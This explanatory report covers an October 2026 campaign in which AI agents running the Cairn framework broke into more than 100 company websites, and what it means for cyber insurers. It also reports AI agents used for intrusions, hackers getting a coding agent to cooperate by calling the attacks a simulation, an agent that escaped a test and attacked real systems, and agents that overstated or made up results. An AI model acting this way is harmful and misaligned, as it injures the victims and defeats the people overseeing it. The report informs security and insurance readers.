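# How insurers and security researchers responded to the October 2026 AI-agent website break-ins

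## The break-ins and the basics of cyber insurance

In the autumn of 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker set AI agents to break into company websites. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. By mid-October the agents had broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, at an estimated cost to the hacker of about $5,000. Reuters reported the campaign on October 19 in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026). NorForge, the security company that discovered the campaign, published its findings the same day.

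Many businesses insure themselves against the costs of a break-in, and the price of that insurance depends on how often break-ins happen and how much each one costs. Cheap and largely automatic attacks could change both. The insurance press picked up the story at once. On October 20, Claims Journal, which is written for people who handle claims, reprinted the Reuters article as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Insurers said little about this campaign by name. Most of what they and their brokers published in those months concerns AI-run attacks in general rather than NorForge's findings.

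### The exposed control panels

The discovery began with a September 2026 report by the Israeli firm Gambit Security, which described a criminal campaign against online marketplaces. This was apparently the campaign in which, by Satter's account, attackers used AI agents to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. Gambit had got hold of a server where the attackers kept their tools. Drawing on Gambit's report, Snorre Fagerland (2026) writes in *Inside Cairn* that the tools included Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. Programs of this type often come with a web page from which the operator controls them, and some operators leave that page open to anyone who finds it.

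Fagerland is the principal threat researcher at NorForge. *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, describes NorForge as Norwegian-led. Around October 2 he began finding open Cairn panels, a handful at first and then more as new ones came online. He set aside the empty panels and those that seemed to belong to legitimate testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weak points. That left more than 20 that he thought were likely malicious. An open panel shows the operator's instructions, the list of targets and the agents' progress, so Fagerland could follow the attacks as they happened.

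All of these operators seemed to be after money, and he saw no obvious state-sponsored activity. He cautions that a state's hackers presumably know how to secure a dashboard. His sample includes only careless operators, so we can infer little from it about how many careful ones use the same tools.

One of the hackers Fagerland watched stole a trove of credit card data, and another tried to get AI agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. The busiest worked in Chinese. Fagerland sorted the panels into clusters by the information that linked them, and this cluster, AIA0001, had 14 panels holding more than 1,100 attack projects. He has high confidence that it is malicious. He calls it a "cluster" and a "group", while Satter writes of one hacker. Shared traces can link panels to a single operation without showing how many people run it, so "one hacker" is best read as Reuters's interpretation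 of the evidence. "Chinese-speaking" refers to the language of the instructions, not anyone's nationality, but the Tom's Hardware headline, *A Chinese hacker used AI agents to break into more than 100*, describes the hacker as Chinese.

Fagerland gave Reuters his report before publication. It named no victims, because the panels displayed passwords and unrepaired weaknesses along with the targets' names. Reuters then reviewed the hacker's Cairn activity itself and identified the victims. This second review has some value because the first came from a company that sells security, but both relied on the same panels.

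### How Cairn works

Cairn is a general problem solver. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) quotes its developer's description of an engine that finds its own route from a given situation to a chosen result across "an unknown state space", meaning that the program starts without information about what lies between the two. Each task is a project with an origin and a goal. Fagerland explains that agents move from one to the other in cycles. An agent chooses something to try (an "intent"), tries it, and posts the result (a "fact") on a board that every other agent on the project can read. The human operator can add hints to the board but does not have to. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the loop ends when the model determines that the goal is met,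 when it runs out of options, or when the operator stops it. Nothing in this design is specific to hacking. The developer, who uses the name le1xia0, wrote on X that the program "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that harmful use was not the intention. The developer acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions.

Several campaigns have used Cairn. By late November, Amazon had become the fourth security company in about two months to document misuse of Cairn, by Help Net Security's count. Zorz covers a case from August and September in which Chinese-speaking attackers gained access to, or data from, 10 of the at least 19 organisations they targeted. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, judged with moderate confidence that those attackers were gathering intelligence for Chinese interests. Their targets included semiconductor suppliers, defence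 bodies and human rights groups. By contrast, the cluster that NorForge found mainly targeted shops.

### What the hacker wanted, and what it cost

Satter reports that the hacker sketched the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters and directed the agents at e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Fagerland reproduces a typical task, which describes its targets as confirmed, real shopping sites in those four countries, with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, where an automated check had shown that a visitor could place an order. He thinks the hacker had also automated much of the work of feeding in tasks. On this evidence, somebody had filtered the list for working, medium-sized shops rather than for famous companies. Deere, the farm equipment maker, may have been on it only because it met the criteria.

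The apparent aim was to profit later from lasting access to the shops' e-commerce and payment systems, meaning a concealed way back in that remains after the first intrusion. A criminal with that access could tamper with a shop's payment page to steal card details, known as web skimming, or sell the access to someone else. Until then, the shop may have lost nothing that it would notice. So for some of the sites breached in October, the losses had not happened yet, and might never happen if the owners found the way in and closed it.

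Satter dates the start of the campaign to September 25. By late in the week before publication, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. NorForge's figure of more than 1,100 projects is a count of tasks on the 14 panels, which need not match the number of sites. The two figures are close enough that the difference is not important.

Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), which summarises NorForge's findings, reports that intrusions that reached their objective took about 23 hours on average. A hundred of these would take 2,300 hours, or about 96 days of continuous work, but the campaign had run for roughly three weeks. The agents must therefore have been working on between four and five sites at once on average for the successes alone, and many more with the thousand or so failures included. A person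 can't do that, and the parallel work probably explains more of the total than the speed of any one attack.

The cost figure covers only what the hacker paid for tokens, the text that the AI models read and wrote. It leaves out everything else, such as servers and the hacker's own time. NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents used, so it estimated an average of about $5 per project, failures included, and a success rate of about 10%. At that rate, each success took ten attempts and cost $50, and a hundred successes cost $5,000. Radar Digital notes that NorForge acknowledged considerable uncertainty in these numbers, and that the groups it watched had different criteria for calling a project complete. Even if the true token cost was ten times higher, or $500 per break-in, the attacks were still cheap.

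The campaign appeared to use both models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic. Anyone can get either, which was part of Fagerland's point when he told Reuters that commercially available agents could now carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human help.

### What the victims said

Three large companies answered Reuters. Deere said that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed." SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said that the hacker had reached a standalone site that held only product support information, and that it had contained the threat. Cummins, an engine manufacturer, was still investigating a report of a possible attack on a website run by an outside vendor. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged that they had been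 compromised. The other victims in the Cairn data did not return messages.

Of more than 100 companies, five responded in substance, and one of those five had not yet confirmed anything. For the rest, the evidence consists of what the agents recorded on the panels and some direct checks. Radar Digital says that NorForge's researchers verified examples of compromise, including access tools still present on attacked sites. This is decent evidence that many of the intrusions were real, but much weaker evidence of harm. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had extracted from the sites, and the three replies from large companies suggest, if taken at face value, that at least some of the break-ins affected only peripheral parts of a business. NorForge said it was working with Reuters to notify the victims and to get the panels taken offline, which depended on the companies that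 hosted them.

### What a cyber policy pays for

Satter's article does not mention whether any of the victims had cyber insurance. If they did, the policy probably ran for one year and covered certain costs of a security failure, up to a limit, after the customer had paid the first part of the loss (the retention, or deductible). Wording varies considerably between insurers, but most policies cover four things.

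Response costs usually come first. The company needs specialists to find out how the intruder got in and whether they are still there, and lawyers to advise on whom it must notify. It may have to write to every affected customer. These costs arise even if the intruder took nothing, because the company has to investigate before it can say so. Deere presumably did some investigation of this kind before stating that it had no indication of access to sensitive information.

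The policy also covers lost income. If a shop has to close its checkout while engineers clean the server, the insurer pays the profit it would have made and the running costs it still has to meet, normally after a waiting period of some hours. Many policies extend this cover to failures at a supplier, which might include an outage at a site like the one Cummins's vendor ran. A product support site like SharkNinja's takes no orders, so an outage there would probably lead to little or no claim for lost income.

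Liability cover deals with claims by other people. Customers may sue over stolen data, regulators may investigate, and the card networks can charge a shop for fraud that follows a leak of card numbers. The insurer pays for the legal defence, settlements and, where the law allows, fines. For the shops on the hacker's list, these claims are potentially the largest cost, and also the slowest to appear, because they depend on what the hacker later does with the access.

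Extortion cover pays for negotiators and sometimes for the ransom when a criminal locks up a company's systems or threatens to publish its data. Satter reports no ransom demand in this campaign.

Cyber policies also contain exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover. Many policies exclude war and some attacks by states. An insurer might therefore pay for a break-in by a Chinese-speaking thief but dispute a claim for one carried out by the Chinese government.

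### How insurers set a price

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a customer, on what terms and at what price. For cyber risks, the underwriter asks about things like backups, login security and how quickly the company installs software updates. Many insurers also scan the applicant's public systems from outside, which is roughly where the hacker's agents started.

Insurers base the price on two estimates. Claim frequency is how often customers claim, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying them gives the expected loss per customer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in every 100 shops claim each year and the average claim is $100,000. The expected loss is then $2,000 per shop. The insurer also has to cover its staff, the broker's commission and a return on the capital that backs its policies, so it might charge $3,200. Claims would take up 62.5% of that. Insurers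 call this share the loss ratio, which is claims paid and expected divided by premiums earned.

Suppose cheap attacks double the number of claims. If the new claims cost as much as the old ones, the expected loss rises to $4,000 and the loss ratio to 125%, so the insurer loses money even before paying its staff. If the new claims are smaller, say $20,000 each for an investigation and a clean-up, the expected loss rises only to $2,400 and the loss ratio to 75%. NorForge's figures are only indirect evidence about claim frequency, because a breached website leads to a claim only if the owner notices, has a policy, and loses more than the retention. The figures provide almost no information about claim severity.

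This arithmetic assumes that one shop's claim doesn't make another's more likely. An insurer with 1,000 such shops would expect 20 claims a year, and in about 19 years out of 20 the number would fall between 11 and 29. But if 300 of the shops rely on the same software and somebody finds a flaw in it, 300 claims can arrive together. At $100,000 each, they would total $30 million, against $3.2 million in premiums. Insurers call many losses from a single cause accumulation, and they tend to fear it more than a steady rise in claims, which they can offset by raising prices at the next renewal. The October campaign doesn't fit clearly into either category, because one operation reached more than 100 companies within weeks but its agents probed the sites one by one.

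Competition also affects prices, regardless of the estimates. The rate is the price of a given amount of cover, so an insurer's total premiums can grow while rates fall if more companies buy. In a soft market, insurers compete for customers by lowering rates and loosening terms. The cyber insurance market seems to have been soft when the news broke. Claims Journal's reprint of the Reuters article linked to a piece from the previous day with a headline about falling cyber rates and rising risks.

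### Insurers, brokers and reinsurers

The insurer collects the premium and is responsible for paying claims. Cyber insurers often also provide a hotline for customers who discover an intrusion and a list of pre-approved investigators and law firms. Some firms that look like insurers are managing general agents, which choose customers and set prices on behalf of insurers that carry most or all of the risk. Several of the best-known cyber insurance companies started as managing general agents, and some of them also sell security services.

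Brokers work for the customer. They advise on how much cover to buy, take the application to several insurers, negotiate the policy wording, and may help with claims. They commonly earn a commission on the premium. Their figures on rates are useful because they see prices from many insurers, but they have an interest in companies buying more cover and in the cover looking dependable.

Reinsurers insure the insurers. In one common arrangement, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums, say half, and pays the same share of every claim. In another, it pays only once an insurer's losses for the year pass an agreed level, which helps in the year with 300 claims but not in the year with 25. Because a reinsurer takes on risk from many insurers, a flaw in widely used software can lead to claims through all of them at once, so it has the strongest reason to ask how many policies a single attack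 could affect. Its answer also affects the shop, because an insurer that pays more for reinsurance, or can't get enough of it, will charge more or offer less coverage.

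## What the insurance and security press reported

The insurance trade press relied on Reuters for its account of the campaign. Insurance Journal, a news site for American property and casualty insurers, published the Reuters article on October 19 as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents, a Few Thousand Dollars* (Satter, 2026). Its sister publication Claims Journal ran the same article a day later. Both kept Satter's byline, and neither independently confirms the Reuters account.

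### What the insurance publications added

Insurance Journal linked Satter's mention of the NorForge report to the report itself. The page also listed a featured story from October 16, three days before the news about the break-ins, about a warning from the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, that AI exclusions could create uncertainty.

Claims Journal made a more pointed addition, a link to the story on falling cyber rates. An editor evidently thought the two subjects belonged together, which is reasonable, but the link is not evidence about prices. A reader who saw falling rates beside low-cost attacks could easily have concluded that insurers were charging too little, but the linked story came out on October 19, the same day as the Reuters article, and probably took no account of the campaign. Claims Journal also seems to add links routinely. Its copy of an earlier article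 by Satter (2026), about a hacker who talked an AI agent past its safeguards, also ends with suggestions for further reading.

Beinsure published Peter Sonner's new version for an insurance audience, *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), on October 26 and filed it under cyber insurance. Its seven section headings cover the victims, the exposed control panels, the agents' methods, the cost, the AI models, the spread of such attacks and the challenges for corporate security. None mentions policies, premiums or claims. Sonner's opening summary ends with concerns about the "cost, speed and accessibility" of automated hacking, which would all matter to an underwriter, but it doesn't connect them to insurance.

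### Where "not script kiddie stuff" came from

The most quoted judgement on the campaign, "It's not script kiddie stuff", comes from one person, Snorre Fagerland of NorForge. "Script kiddie" is hackers' slang for someone who runs other people's hacking tools without understanding them. Claims Journal printed the full text, in which the remark follows a single example.

In that case, after failing to find a weakness in a big company's public application, the agents searched digital records for other systems connected with the company and found a control panel that anyone could reach. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had made its server run their commands. "It's not straightforward to come up with solutions like that," Fagerland told Satter, and then made the remark about script kiddies.

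Satter introduces the example by writing that Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades, was impressed by "some of the techniques". The remark may well cover a few other intrusions, but it can't be read as describing more than 100 of them. Experts usually illustrate a point with a striking case, and the typical break-in may have been much simpler. Satter also writes that the agents "reported" their success, which leaves open whether anyone checked this particular result.

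Other outlets repeated Fagerland's remark without the example that prompted it. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) used the remark to open a headline about the whole campaign. In *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote that Fagerland considered the agents' techniques sophisticated and quoted both of his sentences.

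Some retellings also made it seem that more experts were involved. The Deccan Chronicle, an Indian newspaper, kept the headline of Satter's article but credited the cost estimate to "researchers", and Beinsure said "researchers" had discovered the campaign. The plural isn't exactly wrong, since Fagerland writes "we" throughout his report and has colleagues at NorForge. Satter reported that one researcher admired some of the agents' work, but someone who read several of these versions could think that multiple experts had independently judged the whole campaign to be sophisticated.

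### What else changed in the retelling

Tom's Hardware called the hacker Chinese in its headline, which is all that many people see, but wrote "Chinese-speaking" in the article's first sentence. The difference could matter to an insurer because "Chinese hacker" raises the question of whether a government was involved, and Fagerland saw no obvious sign of that. Harrison Dupré's headline referred to the hacker as a man, though Satter uses "they".

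Tom's Hardware also got the role of the exposed Cairn panels wrong. The panels belonged to the attackers, and they let Fagerland watch. Tom's Hardware reported that the agents "were able to leverage exposed instances" of Cairn, which it misspelled as "Carin", as if the open panels had let the attackers in. An underwriter who relied on this version might ask applicants whether they had left a Cairn panel open, but would learn almost nothing from the answer about whether agents like these could break into the applicant's shop.

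IBTimes UK also misstated the cost, giving it as about $50 "per attack", when Satter's $50 figure is for each successful break-in. At $50 for every one of the 1,200 or so attempts, the hacker would have spent about $60,000, twelve times NorForge's estimate. NorForge's figure of $5 per attempt is the relevant one for working out how many attacks a criminal can afford.

Counts of victims varied too. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026), published on October 20 by the security trade publication SecurityWeek, gives "over 100" in its headline, but the summary that SecurityWeek supplied to search engines gives "hundreds of organizations". Hundreds is true, and even rather low, if it includes failed attempts, but most people would probably take it to mean successful break-ins. Arghire attributes the misuse of Cairn to at least three threat actors (the security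 trade's term for attackers), which brings his account closer to Fagerland's report than the many retellings that mention only one hacker. His headline figure could therefore be read as a total for all of them, though the Reuters count of more than 100 companies is for the Chinese-speaking hacker alone. The 10 organisations in Zorz's November article were involved in a different set of attacks, so they do not belong in the October total.

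Some retellings also made the break-ins sound deeper than the evidence supports. Slashdot's *A Hacker Broke Into John Deere, SharkNinja* (2026) relays an article from The Verge, which drew on NorForge and Reuters. By then the headline described a break-in at the companies themselves, whereas Satter had reported break-ins to websites. An attacker can take over a product support site like SharkNinja's without reaching the company's payroll, factories or customer accounts.

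The most serious error appeared in HuffPost Korea's *웹사이트 1200곳 침입 시도한 AI 에이전트 포착* (roughly, "AI agents caught trying to break into 1,200 websites"; 유, 2026), which opens by claiming that data leaked from more than 100 of the sites. Reuters had not established this, and the Korean article omits both Satter's sentence saying so and the companies' statements. The mistake may have come from the English word "breach", which can mean either a break-in or a data leak.

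In other respects the Korean version is more careful than some of the English ones. It describes the hacker in its headline as a Chinese speaker, presents the intrusion that impressed Fagerland as an example, and leaves out the remark about script kiddies.

### Why data theft matters to an insurer

If an intruder copied customer records, notification and liability add to the cost of the investigation and repairs. Many of these extra costs rise with the number of people in the database.

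Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shop has 40,000 customers and a policy with a $10,000 retention. If the investigation and clean-up cost $25,000, the insurer pays $15,000. If the hacker also took the customer records, and letters and a helpline cost $5 per customer, the total rises to $225,000 and the insurer pays $215,000, before any lawsuit. For 100 such shops, the insurer would pay $1.5 million if no records were stolen and $21.5 million if they were. An insurer that believed the Korean account would expect to pay something like the second figure. The Reuters account doesn't support either figure.

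The hacker may still have taken data. Investigators sometimes can't tell, because the server's logs were poor or the intruder deleted them. Depending on the law that applies, a company that cannot rule out theft may have to notify its customers anyway. And since the hacker apparently wanted lasting access, a shop that lost no data in October could still lose some in December. A claims handler would therefore need to know more than the number of breached websites, including what kind of site the agents had entered, what records it held, and whether the owner had removed the hacker's access.

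### What insurers said about the campaign

No comment on the campaign from an insurer, broker or risk modeller has been found, but only Coalition, a cyber insurer that also sells security services, was searched for by name. The insurers At-Bay, Beazley, CFC and Munich Re, the brokers Marsh and Aon, and CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, were not, and any of them may have commented in a client bulletin or an interview.

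BNN Bloomberg's copy of Satter's article includes a stock photograph whose description mentions a cybersecurity incident at the insurer Canada Life. The description could mislead even a thorough researcher, but it seems to be left over from another story, and Canada Life has no known connection with this one.

Insurers could have thought the campaign important and still said nothing about it publicly. Some of the victims may be their customers, whose affairs they have to keep confidential. NorForge named no victims, so an insurer might not have known in October whether any of its policyholders were among them.

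The industry's views therefore have to come from its statements about AI-run attacks in general. In July, news that an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and attacked real systems prompted Snape's (2026) *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*. Insurance Times' *Rogue AI Hugging Face cyber incident* appears to cover the same incident. It quotes a director of cyber threat intelligence, who argued that as the cost of a full attack approaches zero, criminals could stop being selective, and smaller businesses that had not been worth a team's time would become "viable targets at scale". The prediction closely fits the October campaign against medium-sized shops, but the director made it about three months earlier, in response to an attack that no criminal had ordered.

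Other statements concern policy wording. Sellers's *Autonomous AI hit on Taiwan linked to China* examines gaps in American policies after suspected Chinese hackers used AI agents against Taiwanese government systems in July. Claims Journal published *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* in August 2026. Hinton's *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (2026) describes a framework CyberCube published for working out which kinds of policy would cover different AI losses. In these cases it can be hard to tell who attacked whom, or whether there was an attack at all. The October campaign is clearer on this point because a person chose to break into other people's websites, apparently for money.

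Three days before the Reuters story, the trade site Cyber Insurance News reported a specific change in cover in response to criminals' use of AI. Hinton (2026), in *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill*, describes a hacking platform that the security company Bitsight found for sale on a criminal forum. The platform runs on access keys stolen from other people's AI accounts, so the owner of the key pays for the tokens. Some insurers, including QBE, had already set lower limits for that loss. The limits apply to the bill for running the AI, not to damage to the websites that the AI attacks.

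After the campaign, on November 16, Underhill (2026) reported in *Coalition* the insurer's warning that AI attacks could increase claims and premiums as email compromise and financial fraud became more frequent. On December 1, Woods (2026), in *Viewpoint*, used Coalition's claims data to argue that AI has the greatest immediate effect where criminals can automate methods they already use. That describes the October break-ins fairly well, but Woods sees the effect most clearly in business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into an employee's inbox, often to divert a payment. Such an attack can cost the victim money within days, whereas a hidden way into a shop's website may not lead to a claim for months.

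## Whether the campaign shows a new level of criminal capability

The Cairn panels convinced Snorre Fagerland that one criminal can now do far more than before. "It's a new world now," he told Satter. Researchers who studied similar attacks in the same weeks agreed that AI had made criminals busier, but some thought the work had hardly changed. The difference matters to insurers because it affects how well they can anticipate claims. Underwriters can look for shops with neglected websites and charge them more, but they will catch fewer of the future claims this way if agents also get into well-kept sites.

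Autonomy, meaning how little a person has to do once an attack is under way, is different from skill, meaning how hard the attack is to carry out. A program that searches the internet for one known fault runs without supervision but takes little skill. A highly skilled attack can also involve no automation, as when an expert spends a month getting into one bank by hand.

### What impressed Fagerland

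Before October, Fagerland had assumed that a hacker's agents would need at least some supervision. Satter reports that Fagerland now thinks the technology has obviously moved past that. His main example is the attack in which the agents failed to break into a big company's public application, then reported getting in through a related control panel by exploiting a subtle flaw in how the panel handled data.

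A conventional scanning program would not have got this far, because it checks a site against a list of known faults. The agents had to decide that the main application was not worth pursuing, work out what else belonged to the company, and judge that one fault in one panel was worth hours of trial and error. Professional security testers work in much the same way, and their time is expensive. If agents can do this for the price of tokens, one criminal can run dozens of these attacks at once.

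Gambit Security found an even longer chain in the card-theft campaign that led Fagerland to the panels. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, describes a Cairn project that began with a faulty login form and took about ten steps to reach a second server, getting past the site's one-time login codes on the way. Each step relied on a familiar kind of mistake, and the hard part was seeing that the mistakes could be combined. Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, writes that the tools showed a patience, persistence and creativity that most human attackers would be unlikely to sustain. This is mainly a claim about stamina. A good human hacker could presumably have found the same chain, but would not have looked for one at every medium-sized shop on a long list.

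CrowdStrike, an American security company, drew a similar conclusion from attacks on South Korean banks. *So. Korean Banks Were Likely Hacked by China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (Shim and Goh, 2026) quotes Adam Meyers, the company's head of counter-adversary operations, who called the case significant because AI let one person go after many targets in a very short time. Meyers described the attacker as a human using agents. Fagerland goes further and thinks the agents can also manage complex intrusions without help.

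A year earlier, analysts had good reasons to doubt that AI agents had brought a new level of criminal capability. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers, whom it judged to be working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, with agents doing 80–90% of the work. The research company Forrester objected in *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* that people had still given direction at critical points, and that only the use of AI was new, not the techniques. It also noted Anthropic's admission that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results.

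If agents still exaggerated that badly, the success messages on the Cairn panels would be weak evidence. Sela faced the same problem because some of Gambit's findings rest on the agents' own logs. Gambit checked a substantial part of the logs' claims against the stolen data on the attacker's server and tampered pages on live websites, and the claims matched. NorForge's direct checks were apparently less extensive, but their results were similar. Unreliable reporting by agents seems to have become a much smaller obstacle for criminals than it was in 2025.

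In the October campaign, "start to finish" means up to the goal the hacker typed in, which was lasting access to a shop's systems. Turning that access into money would have come later. The campaign is therefore evidence that agents can get in and stay in without help, but it doesn't show how well they would manage the rest of the crime.

### Other attacks in 2026

Several other campaigns from the same year give some idea of how criminals divide work with AI. In August, *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms* (Satter, 2026) covered an earlier Gambit report on a ransomware gang called Aur0ra. In late October, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarised research by TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security arm. CyberStrikeAI is an open-source security testing tool, as is ARTEX,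 which CrowdStrike says the bank attacker used.

| Campaign | Known victims | How people and AI divided the work | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aur0ra, April–May | 7 firms | Hackers gave orders to a coding agent in 28 chat sessions | Satter |
| Card theft from online shops, from July | At least 27 companies in six days of September; at least 600,000 card records | Agents found weaknesses and broke in; a person typed a few short prompts per target | Sela |
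| South Korean banks, from late September | At least 9 banks targeted; data on about 25,000 customers exposed at one and 119 at another | Probably one person, using ARTEX and Claude Code | Shim and Goh |
| CyberStrikeAI, October | At least 19 organisations probed, 16 or more of them in Japan | 44 agents handled every stage from the first survey to a written report | The Hacker News |
| Cairn campaign, from September 25 | More than 100 companies | A person supplied targets and tactics; agents did the rest | Satter |

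The victim counts measure different things. TrendAI counted 19 organisations whose weaknesses the agents tested, and some of them may have kept the agents out. The nine banks had either disclosed an attack or appeared in local news reports as targets. Sources also differ on the September figure. Reuters gave 25 companies, while Gambit gave at least 27, affected "to varying degrees".

The table suggests that people handed over more of the work to agents as the year went on. Aur0ra's hackers told the agent that the hacking was part of a simulation, then asked for things one at a time, such as any administrator account or any working password. By October, a hacker could write fewer than 100 characters of tactics and leave the agents to work through a queue of shops.

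The trend is less convincing, though, because these attackers are different people with different habits. The Hacker News describes two more attackers from TrendAI's research who were active in the same months. One led the work personally for 24 days in August and September and used a language model to help plan it and write tools. The other, an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January, used AI only to develop tools and scripts. Full automation was available by October, but skilled criminals were still choosing to do much of the work themselves.

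Two rows of the table may also describe the same operation. Both the September card thief and the October hacker wrote short instructions in Chinese, ran Cairn on DeepSeek models and targeted online shops. The card-theft campaign was still running on September 22, when Gambit published its report and tried to get the attacker's servers taken down, and the October campaign began three days later. This evidence is only circumstantial, because many people write Chinese and can download Cairn, and The Next Web's *AI agents stole 600,000 credit cards for about $25 a target* (2026) notes that Gambit does not tie the campaign to any named group or country. Still, using the number of cases to show how fast such attacks are spreading could count one operation twice.

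The card-theft campaign also shows most clearly what the human still did. Sela calls it "almost entirely unattended", yet the operator typed 1,951 prompts in 260 sessions, or seven or eight per session. Sela's description can still be fair, because a few prompts per target is very little supervision for any one break-in, even if the total took a good deal of time at a keyboard. Some prompts were just orders to start. Others called for judgement, as when the operator asked whether a report contained anything worth pursuing, or whether the code added to a shop's order confirmation page would stand out.

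The last of these came after the agents had broken in, and involved making money from the access. Gambit found that the operator used one agent program, Hermes, to steer that stage and left the break-ins to Cairn. If the October hacker, who breached more than 100 companies, planned to work the same way, the hacker would still have had to spend hours on each one that looked profitable. This might limit the losses, because one person can exploit only so many shops at a time, but it might not do so for long, since a thief can also sell the access.

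On present evidence, the September campaign was much the more harmful of the two, even though it had fewer known victims. The 600,000 card records came from only two companies. Accounts differ on how many websites the campaign left with card skimmers. Sela counts five companies in the impact that Gambit could account for, while The Next Web reports confirmed skimmers at 19 named victims and others on more than 100 further websites. In at least one case, the agents' clean-up routine also destroyed a victim's data, which Gambit's researchers attribute to instructions in the attacker's playbook. A shop could therefore suffer a long outage even if the thief only wanted card numbers.

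In the week before the Reuters story, Bitsight said that discussions about how to use autonomous agents were surging on criminal forums, according to Satter, who gives no figures. But forum members discuss many things they never manage to do, and talk would probably surge after a run of news stories about AI hacking even if few members had tried it. The AI hacking platform that Bitsight found for sale is somewhat better evidence of demand, since a seller presumably expects buyers.

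### The case for cheap volume

TrendAI's researchers drew a less dramatic lesson from Japan. They said AI has given attackers a larger workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". In their view, the kinds of weakness have stayed the same, but an attacker can now try thousands of doors at once. Thomas Havdal Rydland, who leads threat intelligence at the Norwegian security centre of the IT company Advania, took a similar view of the month as a whole. In *Cyberrisikoen er høy. Hva gjør du nå?* (roughly, "The cyber risk is high. What do you do now?"), Rydland (2026) writes that October showed attackers need neither new methods nor advanced tools as long as they find something the defenders have forgotten. The article opens with attacks on refrigerated display cases across Europe and a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, which attackers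 exploited within days.

TrendAI was describing attacks in Japan, and Rydland was generalising about a month, so neither was assessing NorForge's campaign. The same material could still support an argument that the campaign shows no new level of criminal capability. More than nine in ten of the attempts had not succeeded when Reuters counted them. The hacker had chosen ordinary working shops, few of which can afford a security team, and SharkNinja's breached site held only product support information. A person chose the targets and the preferred tactics, then left 14 control panels publicly accessible. On this account, the hacker made 1,200 cheap attempts and succeeded only against websites that nobody had been maintaining.

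The low success rate is weaker support for this than it seems. Some of the attempts were presumably still running when Reuters counted them. More importantly, the rate depends on the shops as well as the agents. Suppose one shop in ten has a fault that a competent professional could find and use within a day or two. Agents as good as that professional would then succeed about 10% of the time. So would a crude program, if one shop in ten had left an old and well-known hole unrepaired. Someone could distinguish these cases by attacking the same sites with an ordinary scanner and counting how many it opened. The agents added little if the scanner opened 90 of the 100, but Fagerland is right if it opened 10. Nobody has published such a comparison, and making one would be legally difficult.

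Successful attacks took about 23 hours on average. Checking for a well-known hole usually takes minutes, so the average should have been much shorter if most of the sites had one. This supports Fagerland's view, though not decisively. A few very long attacks can pull up an average, agents waste time on ideas that lead nowhere, and the recorded time may include installing a way back in. The typical break-in could still have used a simple flaw that the agents took a long time to find.

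SharkNinja's support site may not be as good an example of a weak target as it first appears. The hacker's list was meant to include only sites where visitors could place orders, which would have excluded a site with only product support information. The agents may have started at the company's shop, made no progress, and moved to something less well defended at the same company, as they did in the case that impressed Fagerland. It is also possible that the hacker's filter made mistakes. Neither Reuters nor SharkNinja has said how it happened. If the agents did move from the shop to the support site, both the company's claim that they reached only a minor site and Fagerland's view that getting there took some ingenuity would be right.

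Fagerland doesn't deny that a person set the goals, and he thinks the hacker had automated feeding tasks to the agents, which is itself a human contribution. TrendAI has described 44 agents running an attack through all its stages, so it doesn't deny that they can. Both would accept that most attempts failed and that one person can now attack far more organisations than before. They disagree about how hard the successful break-ins were, and the public evidence on that from this campaign is mostly one detailed example and an average time.

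Attack chains like the one in Gambit's report make the two accounts easier to reconcile. Every flaw in the chain was of a familiar type, as TrendAI would expect, but an attacker had to exploit about ten of them in the right order. The shop owner could have stopped the attack by fixing almost any one of them. A scanner that rates each flaw separately might have marked several as minor, and an underwriter who relied on its report could have thought the shop a reasonable risk.

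### How much skill the hacker needed

Fagerland was describing what the agents did when he said that the work was "not script kiddie stuff". A hacker who downloads Cairn, connects it to a commercial model and types a few lines of instructions could still be a script kiddie in the ordinary sense. In that case, the new capability would be in the script kiddie's tools, which can do work that used to require an expert.

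The October hacker was probably more capable than that. Somebody had set up 14 panels, listed shops by country and traffic, tested whether each could take an order, and connected all of this to the agents. An AI model might have written the code, but a person had to want such a system and notice when it broke. Running a business with a lot of software takes similar skills, which have little to do with finding faults in websites.

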